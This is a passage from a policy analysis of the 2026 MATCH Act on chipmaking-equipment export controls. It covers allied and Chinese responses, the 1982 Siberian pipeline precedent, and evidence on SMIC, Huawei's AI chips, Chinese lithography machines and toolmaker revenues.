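The countrywide controls exempt existing fabs in China owned by non-Chinese companies, mainly helping Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. A fab sold to a Chinese buyer would lose the exemption, and a new fab wouldn't get one. The bills don't specify whether a new building at an old site counts as an existing fab. BIS could keep requiring the annual approvals it introduced for the Korean companies, because the exemption applies only to the act's own controls.

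### How the Senate version differs

The Senate's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), has the same 60-, 90- and 150-day deadlines. It is somewhat kinder to allies, though stricter about American parts:

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting against an ally | List the country as not having matched | Certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would harm national security |
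| American content that triggers control | Any controlled American part | Any American part |
| When a Chinese machine is good enough to end the control | Made in "high volume" and comparable to the market leader's | Output could meet 75 percent of demand from countries of concern, and advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as happy to use it |
| Factories tied to named companies | Includes past ownership and work done at their direction | Present ownership and ties only |
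| Service ban if one ally holds out | Applies to servicing by any country's engineers | Applies to equipment under the holdout's jurisdiction |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The first difference probably matters most. The House bill only requires the agencies to check whether a country has matched the controls, while the Senate bill also requires them to certify that they have "exhausted available diplomatic channels". An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Netherlands could keep talking and decline to make that certification. The Senate bill also describes an agreement reached with positive incentives as the best route to alignment, but it doesn't fund any incentives.

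Under the House version of the service ban, matching the American controls wouldn't guarantee that a country's engineers were exempt from needing American licences. If Japan matched the controls and the Netherlands didn't, Japanese engineers could still need them. That would give allies a reason to press each other to comply.

On 22 April Baumgartner offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a replacement for the act's whole text, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the sponsors had removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies. These changes made the act more acceptable to American toolmakers, but it kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines, which would hurt ASML most.

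### Into the defence bill

The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own vote.

By July the MATCH Act was one of three export control bills under discussion for the Senate's version of the defence bill. The technology industry opposed all three, and the administration had not publicly taken a position, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, still had only a Senate committee's draft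 to compare with the House bill.

The Megaspeed scandal gave all the chip measures new momentum in November. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that a few days later Banks said Ricketts and two other senators also had export control legislation "baked into that bill". The scandal over smuggled chips therefore also helped a bill about lithography machines, even though the machines reach China by quite different routes.

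IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. But the House's final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), carries the same date, and The Business Times reports that it includes the MATCH Act. At that point, the House was still preparing to vote on the package, which also needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law.

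### The case for a deadline

Supporters complain that American companies face stricter rules than their competitors. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can service advanced machines in fabs where Lam, KLA and Applied Materials can't. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, a statement from Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office, promises "a level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers". The complaint is fair, especially where Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms. But loosening the American rules would also level the field, so the case for tightening the allies' rules has to rest on security as well.

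Supporters argue on security grounds that negotiation has been too slow. The Netherlands and Japan took about five years to get from the first dispute over EUV to national control lists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) argues that critical gaps remain even after the two countries' 2023 agreement with the United States. Allied firms can still sell older lithography machines that can make AI chips, and their servicing keeps installed machines running longer. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) calls these machines the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain.

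A deadline could also help with the holdout problem. In the earlier example of two allies, each got 1 if both stopped selling, but could get 2 by holding out while the other stopped. If the United States imposes a penalty worth more than 1 on holdouts, stopping becomes the better choice for an ally that expects the other to stop. An ally that expects the other to keep selling would lose 3 by stopping alone and nothing by holding out, so the penalty would have to exceed 3. A moderate threat therefore works best if the Netherlands and Japan already trust each other to comply.

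Many in Congress also want controls that a president can't trade away. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal with China, which showed allies that American export rules were negotiable. When President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump over export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Two of those senators, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim, had cosponsored the MATCH Act.

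A law would be harder to suspend than a BIS rule, but it would leave the president some discretion. The April bills require a policy of denying licences, but BIS would still decide each application, and an administration could enforce the rules weakly. The effect on allies would be more certain, because no future president could offer the Netherlands a permanent exemption in return for partial cooperation.

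### Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government has opposed the act since at least June 2026, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met the American commerce secretary to argue against it (24matins, *L'Europe conteste le nouveau tour de vis américain sur les puces*, 2026). In November the government formally rejected it, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that such reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

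In December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress, and Sjoerdsma made an urgent trip to Washington (The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026)). Sjoerdsma left a trade mission in the United Arab Emirates for two planned days of talks, starting the day after the House text came out.

The sovereignty argument is partly about a change in how the United States uses its power. BIS already claims jurisdiction over nearly every new ASML machine, and the Netherlands has accepted this because its exporters are exempt. The act would make that exemption conditional on policies written by Congress. Sjoerdsma can now approve or refuse an export for Dutch reasons. Under the act, the Netherlands could still refuse exports, but its approval would no longer be enough to allow them.

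IO+ reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, wanted allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation instead of having one impose them on the others. Supporters of forcing allies to match American rules would answer that consultation has been going on since 2018.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. That looks like an upper limit, since it's hard to reach without counting nearly everything ASML sells in China, and the company could probably keep selling dry machines to fabs that the act doesn't cover. ASML's warning that the act would speed up Chinese development of rival machines is plausible, because Chinese toolmakers would gain a guaranteed market for immersion machines. But China has wanted its own lithography industry since at least 2015, so the act would add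 to an effort already well under way.

The Dutch also worry that China will retaliate, as it did in the Nexperia dispute. The April bills would direct agencies to assess incentives for allies, but would not guarantee compensation if China retaliates again.

### Beijing and Tokyo

Chinese state media have encouraged the Dutch to resist. *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes an analyst who accuses the United States of bullying and calls for a more unified European response. China can also penalise compliance, for example by restricting rare earth exports again. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, Chinese companies can sue organisations that help carry out foreign measures China considers discriminatory. ASML has subsidiaries and engineers in China, so a fab that lost its service contract might sue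 it there.

Japan's position is harder to judge because the Dutch have made most of the public case against the bill. Japan has at least as much at stake. Nikon makes immersion machines, Tokyo Electron sells and services a wide range of equipment in China, and Chinese restrictions on rare earths have already hurt Japanese industry. But Japan depends heavily on the United States for its defence, and a public quarrel could do it more harm than a quiet request for exemptions. It may also expect to benefit if the Dutch succeed in weakening the bill. Japan looks more likely than the Netherlands to accept a negotiated list of extra items, though its silence is weak evidence either way.

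### What a European blocking law could do

The EU adopted a blocking statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on companies trading with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, stops European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for their losses. The European Commission could propose adding the MATCH Act to the annex. Šefčovič didn't threaten this or any other specific measure in the criticism reported by IO+.

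The EU's blocking statute hasn't worked well against determined American pressure. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the EU added the revived American sanctions to the statute's list of foreign laws that European companies may not obey. The French oil company Total still gave up a large gas project in Iran, because losing access to American banks and investors would have cost it far more. In 2021 the EU's top court ruled that a company may end a contract without giving reasons, but that it must show it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying a listed American law.

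Under such a law, ASML could face Dutch penalties for obeying the United States and American penalties for disobeying. The statute lets companies ask the Commission for permission to comply with American rules if they would otherwise suffer serious damage, and ASML would have a strong case. A blocking law might then let the EU protest without changing what ASML ships.

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023, fits the situation better. It defines economic coercion as using trade or investment measures to interfere with a choice that belongs to the EU or a member state, and the MATCH Act would openly press the Netherlands to adopt a particular policy. If enough member states agreed that this was coercion, the EU could respond with tariffs or limit American companies' access to public contracts and services markets. Such a response would shift the cost from ASML to American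 exporters. It would also risk a trade war, and other member states might not want one over a Dutch company's sales to China. The EU hadn't used the instrument by early 2026, even after Trump threatened several members with tariffs over Greenland.

### The gas pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States tried something similar in 1982 and gave up within five months. Western European companies had contracts to supply pipes, turbines and compressors for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. The Reagan administration feared that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas and that the sales would earn Moscow hard currency. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from exporting equipment for the pipeline.

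The American company General Electric then couldn't ship turbine rotors to the British, West German and Italian firms that built turbines around them. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, had a licence to make the same rotors. Caterpillar, an American maker of heavy machinery, lost an order for pipelaying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

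European governments told their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from complying with the American order. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, another American-owned firm, to supply equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court ruled that international law gave the United States no basis for controlling a Dutch company's exports in this way.

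The administration punished several of the companies by cutting off their access to American oil and gas equipment. This hurt them but didn't stop the deliveries. The dispute was dividing NATO shortly before the planned deployment of new American missiles in Europe, and European leaders pointed out that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union grain. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions, citing an agreement with the allies to study their trade with the Soviet Union and strengthen CoCom's controls. France denied being part of any such agreement. Siberian gas reached France through the new pipeline in early 1984.

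The Dutch could take some encouragement from this dispute. A European court has already rejected an American claim over a Dutch company. American policy also looks inconsistent again, since the United States lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China case by case while Congress tries to stop ASML from servicing old machines. The dispute also shows that an American order has little effect when the host government orders the opposite and the company has the goods ready to ship.

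But ASML is much more exposed to American pressure than the companies of 1982 were. It has factories, thousands of employees and major customers in the United States, and it needs a constant supply of American components. Its advanced lithography machines also need regular parts and servicing by engineers, whereas a turbine can run for years after delivery, so the United States can interfere after a machine is delivered as well as before. However, the United States depends on ASML in a way that it never depended on John Brown, the Scottish turbine maker, so its harshest penalties would hurt American fabs.

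The allies' views of the threat are closer now as well. In 1982 most European governments considered the pipeline a sensible way to diversify their energy supplies. The Dutch government today accepts that advanced chips can strengthen China's army, and it already refuses to license exports of EUV machines to China. That leaves room for a compromise on particular machines or services. But China can hurt the Netherlands in ways the Soviet Union couldn't have without giving up its own gas revenue.

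Reagan imposed the pipeline sanctions by executive action and could end them without asking Congress. Under the House's April bill, by contrast, BIS could formally lift its controls on Dutch equipment only after the Netherlands adopted the policies it was resisting, or after the act expired.

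## Judging whether the controls work

Forcing allies to tighten their rules is worth a dispute with them only if the rules hold China back, and judging whether they do depends partly on the goal. For decades the United States let China buy better machines as the technology improved, but always a few years late. In 2022 the Biden administration moved away from this "sliding scale". Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted "as large of a lead as possible", according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. That goal sets no threshold for success, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether the controls have met it.

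### Six measures and their faults

| Measure | Newest figure | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finest process | SMIC's N+3, about 113 million transistors per square millimetre | Ignores cost and power use |
| Yield (share of chips that work) | About 40% for Huawei's AI chips, early 2025 | Secret, and lower for larger chips |
| Wafers per month | About 50,000 at 7 nm and below, a 2025 estimate | Measures capacity, and mixes phone chips with AI chips |
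| AI chips produced | 600,000 of Huawei's main model planned for 2026 | Some contain parts made in Taiwan |
| Chinese-made share of equipment purchases | 35% in 2025 | Mostly machines for older chips, often with foreign parts |
| Lead time over China | About five years at equal transistor density | Changes with the product compared |

The yield figure comes from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that Huawei had doubled it from 20 percent in a year. The wafer figure comes from outside analysts. Both are more than a year old, though they would be the two most useful numbers for estimating what advanced production costs China.

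Broad output figures can also mislead. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that China's chip output fell 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls". But the main American controls took effect that October, so they can hardly explain a fall over the whole year. The world chip market was also slumping.

### What SMIC has done since its first 7 nm chips

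SMIC has introduced two further versions of its 7 nm process, N+2 and N+3. Chips made with N+2 appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the Kirin 9030, the processor in a phone Huawei launched in late 2025, was made with N+3, and judged that process well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

The most detailed public measurements come from SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) compares a cut-open Kirin with a chip made on TSMC's N6, a process that uses EUV. SMIC fits 113.4 million transistors into each square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 107.7 million. SMIC's finest metal lines have a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm on a current Intel processor.

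SMIC has not overtaken Intel, though that pitch alone would suggest it had. Intel's newest process can fit far more transistors into the same area, and SMIC needs quadruple patterning for lines that TSMC's N6 spaces further apart and prints with double patterning. The gap in power use is much bigger. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it is about five times as efficient. Some of that difference is due to Huawei's core design, so it overstates SMIC's disadvantage.

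Lead time also depends on the comparison. TSMC began making N6 chips in 2020, so SMIC was about five years behind when it matched their density, compared with three or four years behind for its first 7 nm chips. By this measure, the gap has widened a little since the controls began. The gap looks smaller when the Kirin is judged as a whole, because it performs like the best Android phones of three years earlier.

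SMIC can probably go further without EUV. The STEEL team estimates that a next version of its process could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, though it would be harder to develop than N+3 and leave less room for error. Huawei is also turning to "LogicFolding", which stacks layers of circuits. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei’s new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* that the company's next phone chip will use it. Stacking complicates the density measure because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. On that basis, it expects to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031. An AMD chip due in 2026 would reach 460 million when counted the same way.

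SMIC's output is also becoming a less complete measure of China's. According to the STEEL team, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the government's direction. A control aimed at SMIC's fabs would then miss some of the production.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025.

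A wafer has room for about 80 of the large dies in an Ascend 910C. At a 40 percent yield, 32 of them work, and each 910C needs two, so one wafer gives roughly 16 chips. Kessler's 200,000 chips would need 12,500 wafers, about a week of SMIC's estimated capacity. This suggests that Huawei may be short of something other than wafers, though perhaps the yield is worse than reported or SMIC reserves most of its capacity for phones.

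Some of Huawei's dies didn't come from SMIC. According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million of them, enough for up to a million 910Cs. Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can do and better evidence of a failure of enforcement.

The most likely bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips next to the processor to feed it data quickly. The US has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, and CXMT is the main Chinese firm trying to replace it. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight, so CXMT's output would be enough for 250,000 chips, well under half of Huawei's plan.

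There are signs that the shortage has lasted. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked potential buyers of its Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM. Huawei's engineers are due to present a custom memory stack in February 2027 with a connection twice as wide as that of HBM4, the current standard, but a conference paper doesn't show that anyone can make the stack in quantity. CXMT's ordinary memory is closer to the frontier. The STEEL team found it in one version of the Kirin phone, and it was about one generation behind the Samsung memory in another version.

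Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei couldn't meet Chinese demand for its AI chips and was limiting deliveries abroad, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, based on the company's own data. Other Chinese firms are growing too. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 units of an AI chip it compares to Nvidia's H20.

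TrendForce projected that Chinese firms would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, while analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect that share to reach 90 percent. Neither figure is a good measure of capability, because the United States restricts Nvidia's sales and Beijing discourages companies from buying the chips that Washington allows. Chinese firms could therefore win nearly the whole market while their customers lacked enough computing power. Total computing power delivered per year would be a better measure, because an Ascend chip and a leading Nvidia chip do very different amounts of work.

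### Chinese lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the firm whose prototype SMIC had been testing. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to get the first machines.

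ASML sold about 130 immersion machines in 2024, roughly 90 of them to China. Even if Aishengna meets its target for 2027, it will make less than a quarter as many, and a source told Reuters that its machines are far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a fab needs accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, which a handful of deliveries cannot demonstrate.

The Chinese machines may also rely heavily on foreign suppliers. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Financial Times finding that the leading model uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the lenses came from old ASML machines or through middlemen, the supply is limited and Germany may be able to cut it off. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that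 Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion lithography. Machines counted as domestic in the statistics can therefore still stop running if a foreign supplier stops deliveries.

The first deliveries don't prove the AI Futures Project's forecast wrong. In June 2026 the forecasting group predicted that Chinese immersion lithography would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Production started the next month, but five machines a year isn't a commercial scale. James gives an even later date, 2038, for the first viable domestic machine that can make 7 nm chips. The machines were late by the government's own 2015 roadmap.

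EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, with former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

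The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source with 90 percent domestic parts, by the company's own count. It delivers 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts to bring EUV into volume production. At 15 watts, with the same resist, each exposure would take about 17 times as long.

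Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that the controls are pointless. Another thinks research teams are under pressure to justify their state funding. These are good reasons to discount the announcements, but they apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which became known through a leak.

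### Did the controls cause the substitution?

Chinese toolmakers had 10–15 percent of their home market before the controls. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and they now supply 40 percent of the market in etching and thin-film deposition. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell give these figures in CSIS's paper on localisation and argue that the controls greatly accelerated the change.

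They argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Beijing had subsidised the toolmakers since 2014, but Chinese fabs kept buying foreign machines because they worked better, and an unproven etcher can ruin a lot of wafers. The controls made foreign machines risky too, since a fab could lose access to them at any time. Fabs then placed the orders that decades of government pressure had failed to produce, and the toolmakers could improve their machines on real production lines. A New York Fed study supports part of this argument. It found that Chinese firms hit by American controls formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers.

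In an earlier CSIS paper, Gregory Allen argues that Beijing wanted to replace foreign equipment long before anyone restricted it. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 roadmap set a target of 50 percent domestic equipment for 90–32 nm production by 2020. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main controls. Growth in Chinese toolmakers' research spending also slowed somewhat after 2022.

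Allen accepts that American restrictions made China more eager to replace foreign machines. Chinese leaders treated the April 2018 ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE as a turning point. But China also needed the ability to replace those machines. In Allen's account, demand for domestic equipment was already close to its maximum by 2022, and the later controls mainly took away foreign parts and expertise that Chinese toolmakers had been using.

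The long history of Chinese policy shows that the controls didn't create the ambition. But this doesn't refute the argument about customers, because Shivakumar and colleagues also describe the ambition as long-standing. Allen's data end in 2024, before the market share reached 35 percent, and exclude SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. The slower growth Allen found may no longer hold.

The sources for the share figures probably define the market differently, because a jump to 25 percent from Allen's 9.6 percent for 2023, or even from Bernstein's 15, looks too steep for one year. The share also rises when fabs buy fewer foreign machines. If Chinese toolmakers' sales had stayed flat in 2025, foreign sales would have had to fall by 38 percent to lift the share from 25 to 35 percent. A fall that large is unlikely given how much American toolmakers still earned in China in fiscal 2025, and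 much of the increase probably came from Chinese toolmakers selling more.

Shivakumar and colleagues also write that the 35 percent share beat the Made in China 2025 target of 30 percent. But that target, as Allen quotes the roadmap, was for equipment used at 20–14 nm. The 35 percent covers the whole market, and most Chinese machines go to older production lines, so it doesn't show that China met the target.

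### What a comparison across machine types could show

A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing machine types that the controls covered with types they didn't. In an invented example, the Chinese share of the controlled types rises from 10 to 30 percent between 2021 and 2025, while the share of the uncontrolled types rises from 20 to 32 percent. State policy and growing skill could explain a rise of 12 points in both groups. The other 8 points of the rise in the controlled types would be the estimated effect of the controls.

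The comparison is difficult because governments deliberately restricted the machines that are hardest to copy. Chinese firms would have gained ground slowly in those machines anyway, which hides some of the controls' effect. Fear of restrictions also affects machines that nobody has restricted, as it did at YMTC. But Beijing may give extra subsidies for whatever Washington restricts, in which case the estimate would combine the effects of the control and the subsidy.

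Comparing fabs would help with some of this. SMIC and an unlisted fab might buy the same kind of etcher, but only SMIC's supplier needs an American licence. If SMIC switched to Chinese etchers faster, the restriction itself probably mattered. If both switched at the same speed, general fear or government pressure would be a better explanation. Comparing types of machine would also help, because a control should benefit Chinese toolmakers more where only American firms made the machine well and no ally could fill the order than where Tokyo Electron was a ready alternative.

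The rough evidence so far favours Allen. Lithography faces the strictest controls and has one of the lowest Chinese shares, while etching and deposition, where China already had capable firms, show some of the largest gains. Bernstein's 2024 review of the 2015 targets supports the same conclusion. But the same pattern would appear if governments restricted the machines that are hardest to make, so it can't rule out a large effect on the easier ones.

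### Revenue and research at the suppliers

CSIS papers give conflicting accounts of how much the controls cost toolmakers. According to one from 2025, American and allied suppliers lost substantial revenue. But Allen found that toolmakers' sales to China grew, which is hard to reconcile with that loss unless sales would have grown even faster without the controls. Toolmakers told CSIS that they would have, but outsiders can't observe what sales would have been.

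The usual worry is that lost sales will mean less research. The companies' accounts don't show that yet:

| Company | Research spending, fiscal 2022 | Research spending, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Lam Research | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| KLA | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |
| ASML | €3.3 billion | €4.7 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | ¥191 billion | ¥250 billion |

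Tokyo Electron's figures are for the years ending in March 2023 and March 2025. This growth came from two strokes of luck, Chinese stockpiling and the AI boom, so the period provides little evidence of what would happen if China stopped buying during a downturn.

ASML is an early test of how a shrinking Chinese market affects toolmakers. China's share of its sales fell from 36 percent in 2024 to about 16 percent in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had told investors in July 2024 that the company plans around worldwide demand for wafers and doesn't mind which country makes them. So far, AI demand elsewhere has supported his view. ASML's experience is less reassuring for the American toolmakers, which compete with Chinese firms in etching and deposition and could also lose sales outside China if those firms start exporting.

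The best-known estimate of harm comes from a New York Fed study published in April 2024. Its economists identified American firms that supplied Chinese companies under export controls, compared the suppliers' share price movements around the announcements with what the wider market would predict, and then tracked the firms' business relationships and accounts. According to CSIS's summary, share prices fell by 2.5 percent and stayed down for at least 20 days, a loss of $130 billion in market value. Revenue, profits, bank credit and employment also fell, but capital spending held steady. The suppliers cut ties even with Chinese customers that weren't under controls, and the economists found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with ones in allied countries.

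CSIS presents this as the effect of the October 2022 rules on the chip industry, but the study must have included large firms in other industries. If $130 billion was 2.5 percent of the affected firms' value, they were worth about $5.2 trillion together, far more than the whole American chip industry at the time. The study is therefore better evidence about export controls in general than about chipmaking equipment. The stable capital spending also fits the toolmakers' rising research budgets, since the firms lost business but have not so far cut long-term investment.

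Other figures in the debate are weaker evidence. An index of American chip shares fell 8 percent after the October 2022 announcement and later recovered. CSIS links a 49 percent fall in the memory maker Micron's fiscal 2023 revenue to a Chinese ban on some of its sales. But the ban came in May 2023, about three months before the fiscal year ended, and memory prices had already collapsed.

### Where the assessments part

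| Assessment | Conclusion | Assumption it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Controls make China's progress harder and dearer | Chinese toolmakers mainly lack know-how and parts |
| Shivakumar and colleagues | Controls slow China briefly and strengthen its industry | Chinese toolmakers mainly lacked willing customers |
| Reinsch and colleagues | Unilateral controls help foreign rivals | Allies will go on selling |
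| STEEL team | Controls raised SMIC's costs without stopping it | Good-enough chips can still matter strategically |

Allen disagrees with Shivakumar's group most directly about what was holding Chinese toolmakers back. The obstacle may differ between machines. A Chinese cleaning machine that already works well mostly needs a fab to try it, so controls on foreign ones would probably help its maker. A lithography machine that can't align its patterns accurately needs better optics and engineers, which a guaranteed customer won't supply. If so, both papers could be right about different parts of the market, and broad controls on ordinary equipment would be harder to justify than controls on lithography.

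They also disagree about what China would have done if the sales had continued. Allen compares them to selling China nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while still funding its own shipyards, so the sales wouldn't preserve America's lead. The comparison fits the Chinese government better than it fits Chinese fabs. A navy has one owner with one aim, whereas a fab also has to produce cheap chips, and for years many fabs chose foreign machines over the ones Beijing wanted them to buy. Continued sales could plausibly have kept those fabs as customers for longer, while also teaching them more.

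Whether the controls work also depends on the time horizon. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written after the October 2023 rules, found that they were hurting Chinese chipmakers. SMIC expected a delay of one or two quarters at a new plant because it couldn't get key equipment, and YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff. By 2025 CSIS was calling the controls "at best a short-term palliative". Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who introduced them, had spoken of a programme lasting five or six years. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive could accept CSIS's description and still count the delay as a success, while someone worried about who will dominate chipmaking in 2040 would give much more weight to the Chinese toolmakers that have grown under the controls.
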